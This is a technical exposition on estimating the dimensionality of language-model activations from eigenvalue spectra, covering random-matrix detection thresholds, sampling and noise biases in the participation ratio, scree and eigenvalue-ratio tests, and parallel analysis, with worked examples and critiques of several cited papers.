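A sloping sample spectrum is not evidence that the true spectrum slopes. Sampling can also hide a real drop in the true spectrum. *Recovery of spectrum from estimated covariance matrices and statistical kernels* (Amsalu, Duan and colleagues, 2018) describes the sample spectrum as a smoothed version of the true one. If each of k topics in a set of documents has its own word frequencies, the true spectrum should have an elbow after the k-th eigenvalue, but researchers often see no elbow in the sample spectrum. This is a problem for rules that estimate dimension by locating a drop.

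Amsalu and colleagues tried to undo the smoothing numerically. Their simpler formula closely recovered the true spectrum for normally distributed data with at least two samples per coordinate, and a second method needed only about one. Both did badly when the true spectrum was too flat. The noise in the running example has a perfectly flat spectrum, so it is one of the difficult cases.

### The detection threshold

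Now add signal of variance s along one direction, so that its population eigenvalue is ℓ = σ² + s. One might expect any real signal to raise the largest sample eigenvalue at least slightly. For large d and N, it does so only above a threshold:

ℓ > σ²(1 + √(d/N)).

Below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to the same edge as it would for pure noise. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved this for complex normal data with at least as many samples as coordinates, and conjectured that real data have the same critical value. Baik and Silverstein proved it for real and complex data, without assuming a normal distribution and for any ratio of coordinates to samples. Their version is the one that applies to activations, including the running example at N = 500.

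Subtracting σ² from both sides gives s > σ²√(d/N), and solving for N gives the sample size:

N > d(σ²/s)².

Because of the square, doubling the noise variance or halving the signal variance quadruples the samples needed. In the running example, the formula gives N > 1.7 for u₁, N > 16 for u₂ and N > 1,000 for u₃. The theorem applies to large samples, so the two small figures mean only that u₁ and u₂ are easy to detect. At N = 500, the spectrum shows no sign of u₃, so a researcher would count two signal directions instead of three.

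When the covariance is noise plus spikes of strength θ, a spike is detectable if θ > σ²√c, or equivalently if the whole eigenvalue, σ² + θ, exceeds σ²(1 + √c). *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) applies the second threshold to θ alone, requiring θ > σ²(1 + √c). Under that stricter condition, a weak signal such as the one along u₃, which has variance 1, would remain undetectable at any sample size.

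The threshold also applies only to the spectrum, so a labelled dataset can partly recover a direction that PCA misses. Suppose the researcher knows the score c for each of the 500 inputs, for example from labels. Multiplying each activation vector by its score and averaging the results gives an estimate of u₃ with noise of squared length d/N = 2. The squared cosine between this estimate and u₃ is about 1/3, which is poor but far better than chance.

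### Where visible spikes appear

A direction above the threshold does produce a spike, but too high. With σ² = 1, its sample eigenvalue converges to

ℓ(1 + c/(ℓ − 1)) = ℓ + cℓ/(ℓ − 1).

For a strong signal, the excess is close to c = d/N. In a finite sample, the noise in each of the other directions correlates slightly with the signal by chance. PCA tilts its direction to include these correlations. Each adds about 1/N to the variance, and there are about d of them.

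The table applies the formula to the running example.

| N | Marchenko–Pastur edge | Spike for u₁ (true 25) | Spike for u₂ (true 9) | Spike for u₃ (true 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.47 | 30.2 | 14.6 | none |
| 500 | 5.83 | 27.1 | 11.25 | none |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 26.0 | 10.1 | at the edge |
| 2,000 | 2.91 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| 5,000 | 2.09 | 25.2 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| 50,000 | 1.30 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 2.04 |

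At N = 500, the largest noise eigenvalue is nearly three times the true eigenvalue of u₃. At N = 5,000, all three signal directions are visible, and the eigenvalues of the two strongest are close to their true values.

These are limits for infinitely large matrices, but they work well at moderate sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 samples with 2,000 coordinates and population eigenvalues of 3 and 4, for which the formula gives sample eigenvalues of 6 and 6.67. One normally distributed dataset gave 5.85 and 6.40, and a dataset whose underlying entries were all −1 or 1 gave 6.01 and 6.73.

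Chance variation matters more near the threshold. The distance from the spike to the edge is (s − √c)²/s, which is zero at the threshold and grows slowly above it. For u₃ at N = 2,000, twice the minimum sample size, the distance is only 0.09. The theorem of Baik and colleagues gives such a spike a standard deviation of about 0.03 in complex-valued data, and the spike varies somewhat more in real-valued data. Researchers who want to detect a direction reliably should plan for several times the minimum sample size.

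The inflation of a visible spike is easy to correct if the noise has equal variance. If λ is the observed spike, then

s = ½[(λ − 1 − c) + √((λ − 1 − c)² − 4c)].

For λ = 11.25 and c = 2 this returns s = 8, the correct variance of the signal along u₂.

Correcting the eigenvalue does not correct the direction. In this model the squared cosine between a visible sample direction and the true one converges to

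(1 − c/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + c/(ℓ − 1)).

At N = 500, the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.92 for u₁ and 0.78 for u₂, so the estimate of u₂ is 28 degrees off. Projecting the estimated direction out of the activations would leave 22% of u₂'s squared length. At N = 5,000, the squared cosine rises to 0.97 for u₂ but is still only 0.67 for u₃. A count of three directions can therefore be correct even when the estimate of one of them is 35 degrees off.

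### Too few samples lower the participation ratio

Sampling pushes the participation ratio down. To see by how much, take activations with mean zero and write S = XᵀX/N for the sample covariance matrix, where the rows of X are the activation vectors x₁, …, x_N. The sum of the eigenvalues of S is close to the true total Λ, so most of the error in the participation ratio comes from the sum of their squares, which equals

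(1/N²) Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)²,

with i and j running over all the samples.

For two different samples, the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² is Σλₖ², the true sum of squared eigenvalues. There are N(N − 1) such terms, so they contribute almost exactly the right amount. The other N terms pair a sample with itself. There xᵢ·xᵢ is the squared length of the vector, which is close to Λ, so these terms add about Λ²/N. Dividing the sum of squares by Λ² gives

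1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/N + 1/PR(true).

The true participation ratio (PR) of the running example is 625. The formula gives 1/(0.002 + 0.0016) = 278 at N = 500 and 556 at N = 5,000. In general, the estimate is N/(N + PR) times the true value, so coming within 10% of the true value takes about nine times as many samples as the participation ratio, or about 5,600 here.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived a more general law for studies that also sample the neurons:

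1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true),

where P is the number of inputs and Q is the number of recorded neurons. Here the true value refers to an unlimited population of both. They compare the formula to resistors in parallel, where the smallest value has the most influence. In one of their synthetic tests the true dimension was 50. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the law gives a participation ratio of about 29.

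The Q term matters in neuroscience, where an electrode array records only a small part of a brain region. In a language model, researchers can record every coordinate of a layer, so only the inputs are a sample. Chun and colleagues confirmed this using Llama 3 activations with 4,096 coordinates, taken at the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting for sampled inputs alone worked as well as correcting for both sampled inputs and sampled neurons, while correcting for sampled neurons alone did no better than the raw participation ratio. Their corrected estimator leaves out the terms that pair a sample with itself.

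With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the raw participation ratio was much too low in every layer but kept the same broad profile, rising towards the middle layers and then falling. The formula implies this, since at equal N it preserves the order of the true values, but it also compresses the differences between them. Suppose two conditions have true participation ratios of 100 and 400. With 200 samples each, the estimates are 67 and 133. With 25 samples each, they are 20 and 23.5, so a fourfold difference shrinks to 18%.

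Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, relied on such a comparison. He recorded activations at the last prompt token for 200 problems in each combination of model and benchmark, under prompts that asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning or unrelated rambling. He noted the N − 1 ceiling, recomputed the participation ratio on subsets of 25 to 200 problems, and found that the qualitative differences between prompts were stable. This supports the ordering of the conditions but does not establish the size of the differences, because a biased estimate can give the same ordering at every N.

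Unequal sample sizes are a bigger problem. If two concepts both have a true participation ratio of 100, but one has 50 prompts and the other has 500, the estimates are 33 and 83. Cutting the larger set down to 50 prompts would remove the false difference.

The formula can also be used to roughly check any single estimate. Since 1/PR(sample) is linear in 1/N, two sample sizes are enough to extrapolate to unlimited data. In the running example, the reciprocals are 0.0056 at N = 250 and 0.0036 at N = 500. Doubling the second and subtracting the first gives 0.0016, so the extrapolated PR is 625. However, extrapolation magnifies errors, and a 2% error in the estimate at N = 250 changes the result by about 7%.

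### Noise raises the participation ratio

If the quantity of interest is the participation ratio of the signal alone, the bias runs the other way. Let the signal variances have sum T and sum of squares R. Noise of variance σ² in all d directions changes the participation ratio from T²/R to

(T + dσ²)² / (R + 2σ²T + dσ⁴).

A small σ² can greatly increase the participation ratio, because it adds dσ² to the numerator before squaring and barely changes the denominator. The signal in the running example has T = 33, R = 641 and a participation ratio of 1.70. With σ² = 0.033, less than a seven-hundredth of the variance along u₁, the total noise variance equals the total signal variance and the participation ratio rises to 6.8. It reaches 27 with σ² = 0.1 and 625 with σ² = 1, the example's actual noise level.

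Limited samples and noise both bias the participation ratio. At N = 500 it is 278, which is less than half the true value for signal and noise together but 160 times the value for the signal alone. More samples raise it up to 625, which is closer to the combined value but further from the signal's. Collecting more activations therefore cannot recover the signal's dimension with this estimate. The researcher has to separate signal from noise, for instance by repeated measurement.

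Noise of this kind can come from rounding as well as from the choice of prompts. Developers often store a model's numbers at low precision to save memory, which adds small errors in all directions. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, studied this rounding mathematically and in GPT-2 and TinyLlama. They found that it flattens the spectrum and raises the stable rank. They interpret the increase as a loss of information, though it could also be read as a sign of richer representations.

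A low participation ratio can also be a sign of failed training. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a GPT-2-sized model eight times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training data. The participation ratio of the early layers was between 98 and 107 in the five runs that succeeded and between 30 and 46 in the three that failed. At equal N, sampling bias narrows such a gap, so it is unlikely to have caused this one.

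### Which assumptions real activations break

The formulas above assume independent samples, finite fourth moments (which limits how often extreme values occur) and noise of equal variance in every direction. Language-model activations can violate each of these assumptions, usually in ways that make noise look like structure.

In a sample of N inputs, one input of squared length L adds an eigenvalue of about L/N along its own direction, so a single unusually long vector can produce a large eigenvalue. A typical vector in the running example has squared length 1,033 and adds about 2 at N = 500. A vector ten times as long would add about 207, because its squared length is 100 times greater. That is far above the spike of 27.1 for u₁.

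Unequal vector lengths also reduce the effective number of samples. Chun and colleagues show that 1/N in the participation-ratio formula should be 1/(Nψ), where ψ is the square of the mean squared length, divided by the mean fourth power of the lengths. If all lengths are equal, ψ = 1. If one input in ten is twice as long as the rest, ψ is 0.68, and 500 samples behave like 338. In the earlier example, where one token in a hundred has an activation 100 times longer than the rest, ψ is about 0.01, so 500 samples behave like five.

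Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their activations are correlated. As an extreme case, suppose 5,000 vectors consist of 500 distinct ones, each repeated ten times. Their covariance matrix is the same as that of the 500. A researcher who uses N = 5,000 would put the edge at 2.09 instead of 5.83 and mistake about 200 noise eigenvalues for signal.

Ettori's method for detecting hallucinations (false statements by a model) faces this problem. It compares the spectrum of a sliding window of activation vectors, typically the last 30 tokens, with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Even for independent vectors from a single layer of 4,096 coordinates, a signal would need nearly 12 times the variance of the noise to be visible in a window that short. The detector still reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.89 on Llama models. A trained classifier can use a badly calibrated reference, but counting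 the eigenvalues above the edge requires an accurate one.

**Unequal noise.** Topic and wording produce more variance in some directions than in others. Bai and Yao (2008), in *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model*, extended the theory to this case by allowing the eigenvalues other than the spikes to be arbitrary. If t stands for the noise variances and the average runs over all of them, a population eigenvalue ℓ above them produces a separate spike when

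c · average of t²/(ℓ − t)² < 1,

and the spike appears at ℓ(1 + c · average of t/(ℓ − t)). Setting every t to 1 gives back the earlier formulas.

Suppose half the noise directions in the running example had variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5, with the three signal eigenvalues still at 25, 9 and 2. The average noise variance is still 1, but at N = 5,000 the edge moves from 2.09 to 2.67. The spike for u₃ also moves to 2.67, so it is no longer separate from the noise eigenvalues. Anyone still using 2.09 as the edge would count dozens of noise directions as signal.

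**Slowly decaying spectra.** Huang and colleagues argue that the eigenvalues of language-model embeddings (the input token vectors) follow a power law because word frequencies do, with the k-th largest eigenvalue falling as k^(−α) for α greater than 1. To apply the detection threshold, they keep the first r eigenvalues as signal and treat the rest as noise, replacing each with their average.

That approximation is poor just after the cut. With α = 1.5, d = 4,096 and r = 10, the eleventh eigenvalue is about 190 times the average of the eigenvalues assigned to noise. With as many samples as coordinates, the threshold is only twice the noise variance, so the rule that classified the eleventh direction as noise would also count it as a clear signal. Moving the cut to r = 11 changes the noise average but leaves the same problem for the twelfth direction. The threshold cannot locate a boundary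 between signal and noise in a smooth power law because there isn't one.

Amsalu and colleagues raise a related objection that applies to real data in general. The theorems apply to spectra that settle to a fixed shape as d grows, but in many datasets a few eigenvalues grow in proportion to d while others stay the same size. For such data the limiting formulas are approximations of unknown accuracy, and a researcher can check them only by simulating data with a similar spectrum and the same N.

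## Tests that look for a break in the spectrum

If a few directions carry signal and the rest carry only noise of similar strength, the spectrum should begin with a few large eigenvalues and then drop to a long run of small, similar ones. Several rules estimate the dimension as the number of eigenvalues before this drop. Most come from psychology and economics, where researchers look for a few common causes, called factors, behind many measured variables, such as answers to test questions or stock returns. For activations, the coordinates correspond to the variables and the signal directions to the factors.

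### From the scree plot to the eigenvalue ratio

The best-known rule, which the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed in 1966, is to plot the eigenvalues in decreasing order and count those before the elbow, where the steep part of the curve gives way to a nearly straight tail. Cattell named the tail "scree", after the rubble at the foot of a cliff. Geis (2019), in *Stochastic Approximation EM for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, treats the method as qualitative because it relies on judging the plot by eye. At N = 5,000, the first four sample eigenvalues of the running example are about 25.2, 9.2, 2.4 and 2.1. On a plot tall enough to show the first, the gap between the third and fourth is about 1% of the height, so most people would count two signal directions instead of three.

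The simplest numerical version picks the largest gap, the i for which λᵢ − λᵢ₊₁ is greatest. It tends to pick the first gap, because large eigenvalues usually lie far apart. The econometrician Alexei Onatski (2010), in *Determining the number of factors from empirical distribution of eigenvalues*, took the last gap that exceeds a threshold s instead:

k = max{i ≤ r_max : λᵢ − λᵢ₊₁ ≥ s}.

Here r_max is the largest number of factors the researcher is willing to consider. Onatski showed that the largest noise eigenvalues cluster around a single point while the factor eigenvalues grow without limit, so in a big enough dataset there can't be a wide gap between two of the largest noise eigenvalues. Geis describes how to choose the threshold s. A regression on the next four eigenvalues estimates how quickly the tail is falling, and a gap counts only if it is larger than that trend predicts.

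Onatski's earlier paper, *Testing hypotheses about the number of factors in large factor models* (2009), needs no such threshold, because it divides each gap by the next one:

max over r_min < i ≤ r_max of (λᵢ − λᵢ₊₁)/(λᵢ₊₁ − λᵢ₊₂).

Onatski's test compares the hypothesis that there are r_min factors with the alternative that there are more, up to r_max. Its statistic is the largest value of the ratio (λ_i − λ_{i+1})/(λ_{i+1} − λ_{i+2}) over r_min < i ≤ r_max, where λ_i is the i-th largest eigenvalue. *Eigenvalue tests for the number of latent factors in short panels* (2022) explains that the statistic becomes large under the alternative because, at the last factor, the numerator stays positive while the denominator, a gap between two noise eigenvalues, shrinks towards zero. Onatski tabulated how large the ratio gets by chance. Fan, Guo and Zheng (2019), in *Estimating Number of Factors by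 Adjusted Eigenvalues Thresholding*, also list the i that maximizes the ratio as an estimate of the dimension.

The eigenvalue ratio test divides the eigenvalues themselves. Its estimate is the i, from 1 up to r_max, that maximizes

ER(i) = λᵢ/λᵢ₊₁.

Ahn and Horenstein (2013), in *Eigenvalue Ratio Test for the Number of Factors*, proposed it together with a second estimator, the growth ratio. If Vᵢ = λᵢ₊₁ + λᵢ₊₂ + … is the variance left after removing the top i directions, the growth ratio is

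GR(i) = ln(Vᵢ₋₁/Vᵢ) / ln(Vᵢ/Vᵢ₊₁).

The logarithm in the growth ratio test weakens the influence of a dominant direction. Suppose one direction has variance 900, another has 20, and eighty more have 1 each. The first two eigenvalue ratios are 45 and 20, so the eigenvalue ratio test estimates one dimension. The first two growth ratios are 10.3 and 17.7, so the growth ratio test estimates two.

Ahn and Horenstein assume that factor eigenvalues grow without limit as the number of variables increases, while the other eigenvalues stay bounded. This is reasonable in finance, since each additional stock that moves with the market adds to the market factor's eigenvalue. A trained network has a fixed number of coordinates, so the argument doesn't guarantee that its signal eigenvalues are large enough to detect. In the form given here, both ratio tests also estimate a dimension of at least 1, even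 for pure noise.

### The rules on the running example

The table shows the eigenvalue ratios of the running example, followed by the dimension that each rule gives. The true dimension is 3.

| | N = 500 | N = 5,000 | True spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁/λ₂ | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| λ₂/λ₃ | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| λ₃/λ₄ | about 1 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Eigenvalue ratio | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Growth ratio | 1 | 2 | 2 |
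| Largest gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last gap above a threshold | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Largest ratio of gaps | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 |

At N = 500, the direction u₃ leaves no visible spike, so at most two directions can be counted from the spectrum, and the eigenvalue ratio test gives 1. At N = 5,000, all three spikes are visible, but the test gives 2. More data would not correct this, because in the true spectrum the ratio of 9 to 2 is larger than the ratio of 2 to 1. Around N = 1,000, the first two ratios are nearly equal, at about 2.6 and 2.5, so two researchers who sampled different inputs could easily get different answers.

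The growth ratio gives the same results here because noise makes up about 97% of the total variance. Removing a signal direction hardly changes the remaining variance, so the growth ratios are almost the same as the eigenvalue ratios.

The two rules based on small gaps do better. At N = 5,000, the third gap is about 0.3, while neighbouring eigenvalues at the top of the noise are typically about 0.015 apart. Any threshold between these two values gives an estimate of 3. The ratio of gaps is about 22 at the second eigenvalue and about 21 at the third, so either could be larger by chance. With 50,000 samples, the ratio at the third is clearly larger. Both rules benefit from the example's equal noise, which keeps the noise eigenvalues close together.

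### One strong direction can hide the others

The eigenvalue ratio test places the boundary between signal and noise at the largest relative drop between consecutive eigenvalues. This is correct only if no drop within the signal is larger. In the running example at N = 5,000, a third direction becomes visible once its signal variance exceeds about 0.45. With the other two directions unchanged, the ratio test would estimate three dimensions only if that variance exceeded about 4.5.

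Li, Wang and Yao (2014), in *Identifying the number of factors from singular values*, describe how a ratio estimator can miss weaker factors in time series. An earlier proof that the estimator finds the right number of factors assumed that, as the number of variables increases, all the factors grow in strength at the same rate. If there are three levels of strength, the estimator finds only the strongest group. A two-step version finds the top two groups, but researchers don't know in advance how many levels there are.

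An alternative test uses the ratio λᵢ₊₁/λᵢ, which is close to 1 for neighbouring noise eigenvalues. It counts the eigenvalues that come before the ratio first enters a narrow interval just below 1. In the running example at N = 5,000, the ratios are 0.37, 0.26, 0.87 and 0.99, so an interval starting at 0.95 gives an estimate of 3. At N = 500 the estimate is 2. An adaptation of this test should require several consecutive ratios near 1, because signal eigenvalues can also be equal, as two are when points are spread evenly around a circle.

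A more sensitive rule can also count too many directions. Geis simulated 5,000 people's answers to 100 test questions that depended on a single ability, then fitted models that allowed one, two or five abilities. In the five-ability model, the second to fifth eigenvalues wrongly passed Onatski's gap test. The eigenvalue ratio test correctly gave 1. However, the real ability explained 40–47% of the variation and no other component explained more than 2.7%, and the ratio test works best in that situation. It would probably have given 1 even with a weak second ability.

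Unequal noise can also cause overcounting. Fan and colleagues construct a case with K factors where one coordinate is noisier than the others. As the data grow, the eigenvalue ratio, the growth ratio and both of Onatski's estimators all give at least K + 1 with probability approaching one. In the running example, raising the noise variance of one coordinate from 1 to 100 adds an eigenvalue of about 100. At N = 5,000, the eigenvalue ratios become 4.0, 2.7, 3.8 and 1.15. The ratio test then gives 1 and keeps only the noisy coordinate.

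Fan and colleagues avoid this by using the correlation matrix, which rescales every coordinate to variance 1. They define a common factor as one that affects at least two variables, so they treat anything confined to a single variable as noise. That is sensible for economic data, but a network may represent a concept mainly in a single neuron, and rescaling would remove the spike that concept produces in the spectrum.

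### The cap and the false cliff

The ratio tests need a cap because the sample spectrum always drops abruptly to zero when there are fewer inputs than coordinates. With 500 inputs in the running example, the 499th eigenvalue is about 0.17 and the 500th is zero. A computer usually returns a rounding error of around 10⁻¹⁴ instead of zero, so the ratio between the two is more than a trillion. Without a cap, the eigenvalue ratio test gives a dimension of 499. A scree plot on a logarithmic scale shows the same drop, whatever the network represents.

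A matrix of class means has this problem at a much smaller size. The centred means of the seven weekdays have at most six non-zero eigenvalues, so an uncapped test will usually give 6. A cap of 4 avoids that, but it also rules out 5 and 6 as answers. The ratio of gaps needs three consecutive eigenvalues, so its cap must be at least two below the number of eigenvalues.

A cap just below N − 1 can still be too high. When N is close to d, the smallest non-zero noise eigenvalues are close to zero, and neighbouring ones can differ by a factor of five or more, which is larger than any ratio between the signal directions of the running example. A researcher should therefore set the cap well below both N and d and repeat the test with several caps. An estimate that rises with the cap reflects the choice of cap and gives little information about the network.

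### Spectra without a step

In a power-law spectrum, where the k-th eigenvalue falls as k^(−α), the eigenvalue ratios are

λₖ/λₖ₊₁ = ((k + 1)/k)^α,

which is largest at k = 1 for any positive α. The test therefore gives a dimension of 1 for every power law. With α = 1, the ratios are 2, 1.5, 1.33 and so on. With α = 1.5, the first ratio is 2.83, almost the same as the true λ₁/λ₂ of the running example. The largest gap and the largest ratio of gaps also come first in a power law.

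The result can be misleading. When the eigenvalues of 1,000 coordinates fall as 1/k (α = 1), the first direction holds only 13% of the variance, the participation ratio is 34 and the 90% rank is 473. Onatski's gap rule with a fixed threshold s is also unstable, because its answer depends on s. If the eigenvalues are 100/k, the rule gives 9 for s = 1 and 31 for s = 0.1.

Activations from a real model can produce a similar curve. In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) studied how much information is repeated between the layers of OLMo-2, a 32-billion-parameter language model. For each input, they took the last token's activation vectors from 33 layers as the rows of a matrix H and computed the eigenvalues of HHᵀ. The eigenvalues, averaged over 100,000 inputs, began 58,084, 15,450, 5,972, 2,539, 2,057 and 1,187, and declined gradually to 22. They interpreted this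 as "around 3-4 modes" followed by many smaller ones.

The formal rules give different answers for the same eigenvalues. The eigenvalue ratios begin 3.8, 2.6, 2.4, 1.2 and 1.7, so the ratio test gives 1. The ratios of successive gaps begin 4.5, 2.8 and 7.1, so that rule gives 3. The 7.1 arises because the fourth and fifth eigenvalues are only 482 apart, which is not much more than the standard deviation of either across inputs (330 and 220). The spectrum has no flat tail after the third or fourth eigenvalue. HHᵀ is also uncentred, and neighbouring layers have a correlation of about 0.9, so the first eigenvalue, which is 65% of the total, probably reflects mostly what the layers share. A count of three or four may be good enough for compressing the layers, which was the purpose of the analysis, but these data don't show where signal ends and noise begins.

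### When a large λ₁/λ₂ supports one dimension

Researchers sometimes apply the ratio test informally, concluding that a concept is one-dimensional because λ₁ is many times larger than λ₂. The size of the ratio is poor evidence for this. If u₁ were the only signal direction in the running example, λ₁/λ₂ would be about 4.6 at N = 500, because λ₂ would be the largest noise eigenvalue. The ratio would be higher, about 22, if all three directions were present and the signal along u₁ were ten times stronger, with variance 240, even though u₂ and u₃ would carry as much signal as in the original example.

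A large ratio can also come from how the researcher built the matrix. If the matrix is uncentred, a large mean can dominate it, as may have happened with the 55 harmfulness probes. One unusually long activation vector can also make the first eigenvalue very large. With two classes, the centred class means have only one non-zero eigenvalue, so the ratio is infinite for any concept.

The inference needs a matrix in which the concept is the main thing that varies, for example differences between well-matched prompts. It also needs evidence that λ₂ is no larger than noise alone would produce, which a large gap between λ₁ and λ₂ does not establish. Finally, the sample has to be large enough to reveal a second direction of the size the researcher cares about. With equal noise of variance 1 in 4,096 coordinates, 200 prompts reveal only directions with signal variance above about 4.5, while 20,000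 prompts reveal those above about 0.45. If these conditions hold, the researcher can conclude only that no second direction varies by more than a stated amount over these prompts. A weaker one could still exist and affect the model's behaviour.

### A cliff measured with 200 prompts

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use a sharp drop in a spectrum to support a claim about which directions a model can use. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, they argue that many different steering vectors have the same effect, so finding one that works doesn't identify the direction that represents a concept. Their argument relies on the null space, the set of directions along which a small change in the activations leaves the model's output unchanged. Adding a vector from this space to a steering vector doesn't change the result, so a large null space allows many equivalent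 steering vectors.

The paper estimates the size of the null space from activations for 200 prompts at three depths in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. At each depth, it takes the rank to be the number of singular values of the covariance matrix (which are the same as its eigenvalues) above 0.01. It defines the null-space fraction as (d − rank)/d, but the printed fractions don't match this formula. A rank of 57 out of 4,096 coordinates gives 0.986, while the printed figure is 0.943. All six printed fractions equal 1 − rank/1,000, although neither model has 1,000 coordinates. Elsewhere the paper uses the correct subtraction, 4,096 − 57 = 4,039.

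| Model and depth | Rank | Printed fraction | (d − rank)/d | Minimum possible with 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one quarter | 57 | 0.943 | 0.986 | 0.951 |
| Llama, half | 59 | 0.941 | 0.986 | 0.951 |
| Llama, three quarters | 63 | 0.937 | 0.985 | 0.951 |
| Qwen, one quarter | 139 | 0.861 | 0.932 | 0.903 |
| Qwen, half | 127 | 0.873 | 0.938 | 0.903 |
| Qwen, three quarters | 116 | 0.884 | 0.943 | 0.903 |

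The corrected fractions are larger, but they support the argument less than they seem to, because 200 samples give at most N − 1 = 199 non-zero eigenvalues. That limit alone puts 95.1% of Llama's directions in the null space. Of the 4,039 directions that the first row assigns to the null space, 3,897 are there because of the sample size, and only the other 142 are there because their measured variance is low. With 200 samples of the running example, the same procedure would count 199 directions and put the other 801 in the null space, although every direction in that example has a variance of at least 1.

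The Llama eigenvalues fall below 0.01 after 57 to 63 directions, well short of 199, so this ceiling alone does not explain the drop. One possible reason is that the prompts were alike. Venkatesh and Kurapath generated the prompt pairs for their steering vectors from templates, and if the 200 prompts came from templates too, they may have differed in only a few ways. The number of eigenvalues above 0.01 also depends on the scale of the activations, because making every activation ten times larger multiplies every eigenvalue by 100. The difference between the Llama and Qwen ranks could therefore be partly a difference in scale. For the model's outputs, the paper instead defines effective rank as the number of singular values above 1% of the largest.

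Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the cliff as a stable geometric feature of the models because it appears at all three depths. But if they used the same 200 prompts at every depth, the similarities among the prompts and the ceiling of 199 would carry over too. Repeating the count with 50, 100, 200 and several thousand varied prompts would be more informative than comparing depths. If the rank kept rising, the figure of 57 would reflect the sample. Qwen's highest rank, 139, is 70% of the maximum possible with 200 prompts.

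Even a stable, sharp drop in the spectrum would not measure the null space, because the covariance matrix does not show how later layers respond to a direction. The Jacobian does, since it gives the rate at which each output score changes with each activation coordinate. For example, activations from 200 English prompts might not vary at all along a direction that distinguishes French from English text, but moving along that direction could still change the output.

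The paper nevertheless uses the ranks from the activations as the effective rank of the Jacobian. The authors acknowledge in the limitations section that they did not directly verify that the two null spaces coincide. In their steering experiments, adding a direction perpendicular to the steering vector changed Qwen's output scores 85–105% as much as steering did, which is hard to reconcile with a model whose output is insensitive to most directions.

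The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more prompts cannot resolve the ambiguity, because the prompts all depend on the same small set of directions. They illustrate this with Qwen, assuming that every prompt's output depends on the same 139 of the 2,048 directions. If each prompt instead depended on its own unrelated set of 139, fifteen prompts would be enough for every direction to affect at least one prompt's output. Computing the Jacobian for varied prompts and measuring how much their sets of directions overlap would show which case is closer to the truth.

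## Tests that compare the spectrum with noise

The rules in the previous section rely on a drop within the spectrum. Another approach is to estimate how large an eigenvalue noise alone would produce and keep only the eigenvalues above that level. This compares each eigenvalue with noise instead of with its neighbour, so a weak signal direction can count even if it follows a much stronger one. The result depends on what the researcher uses as noise.

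### Counting eigenvalues above the edge

If the noise is independent and equally strong in every direction, the natural reference is the Marchenko–Pastur edge. In the running example, two sample eigenvalues exceed the edge at N = 500 and three at N = 5,000. The eigenvalue ratio test gave lower estimates of 1 and 2 for the same samples.

The largest noise eigenvalue varies a little from sample to sample. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) quotes a formula for this variation when the noise is normal. By that formula, the eigenvalue typically differs from the edge by about 0.05 at N = 500 and 0.01 at N = 5,000. The eigenvalue for u₃ is 0.3 above the edge at N = 5,000, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

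The edge depends on the noise variance σ², which researchers rarely know. The simplest estimate is the average eigenvalue, which is slightly too high because it includes the signal. In the running example it is 1.033. Using it raises the two edges from 5.83 and 2.09 to 6.02 and 2.16 and leaves both counts unchanged.

Unequal noise is a bigger problem. *EigenTrack* (2025), which uses the spectrum to detect hallucinations, treats the Marchenko–Pastur law as a good approximation for language-model activations. It argues that layer normalization and the usual training methods make activations roughly mean-zero and only weakly correlated across coordinates. But layer normalization rescales each activation vector separately, so two coordinates can still be correlated across tokens.

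Measurements also suggest that the approximation is poor. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, recorded activations from three language models doing addition and removed the directions that carried one arithmetic concept. The largest remaining eigenvalue averaged 6 to 8 times the edge and reached 27 times. The excess could come from other concepts or from uneven noise, and comparing eigenvalues with the edge cannot distinguish the two.

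When a spectrum has no boundary between signal and noise, the count also depends on the sample size. If the eigenvalues of 1,000 coordinates fall as 1/k and the researcher uses the average eigenvalue as σ², about 65 eigenvalues exceed the edge at N = 5,000 and about 100 at N = 50,000. With unlimited data, the count would be 133, the number of eigenvalues above the average.

### Parallel analysis

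Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, takes its reference from artificial data. Horn simulated independent variables with the same variances as the real ones. The version that Andreas Buja and Nermin Eyuboglu published in 1992 permutes the real data instead, and *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes it as widely used. It works as follows:

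1. Centre the data matrix and compute its eigenvalues.
2. Permute the entries of each column separately, so that each coordinate keeps its values but the values in a row no longer come from the same input.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the permuted matrix, and repeat with new permutations.
4. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with a chosen quantile of the largest permuted eigenvalues. If the real one is larger, compare the second with the second, and so on.
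5. Stop at the first failure. The estimated dimension is the number of eigenvalues that passed.

Horn compared each eigenvalue with the average of the simulated ones, while later users often chose the 95th percentile. Dobriban and Owen's algorithm defaults to 19 permutations and the 100th percentile, so an eigenvalue must exceed all 19 permuted values. If the data contain only independent noise, the real matrix and its 19 permuted copies are equally likely to have the largest first eigenvalue, so the chance of a false detection is 1 in 20.

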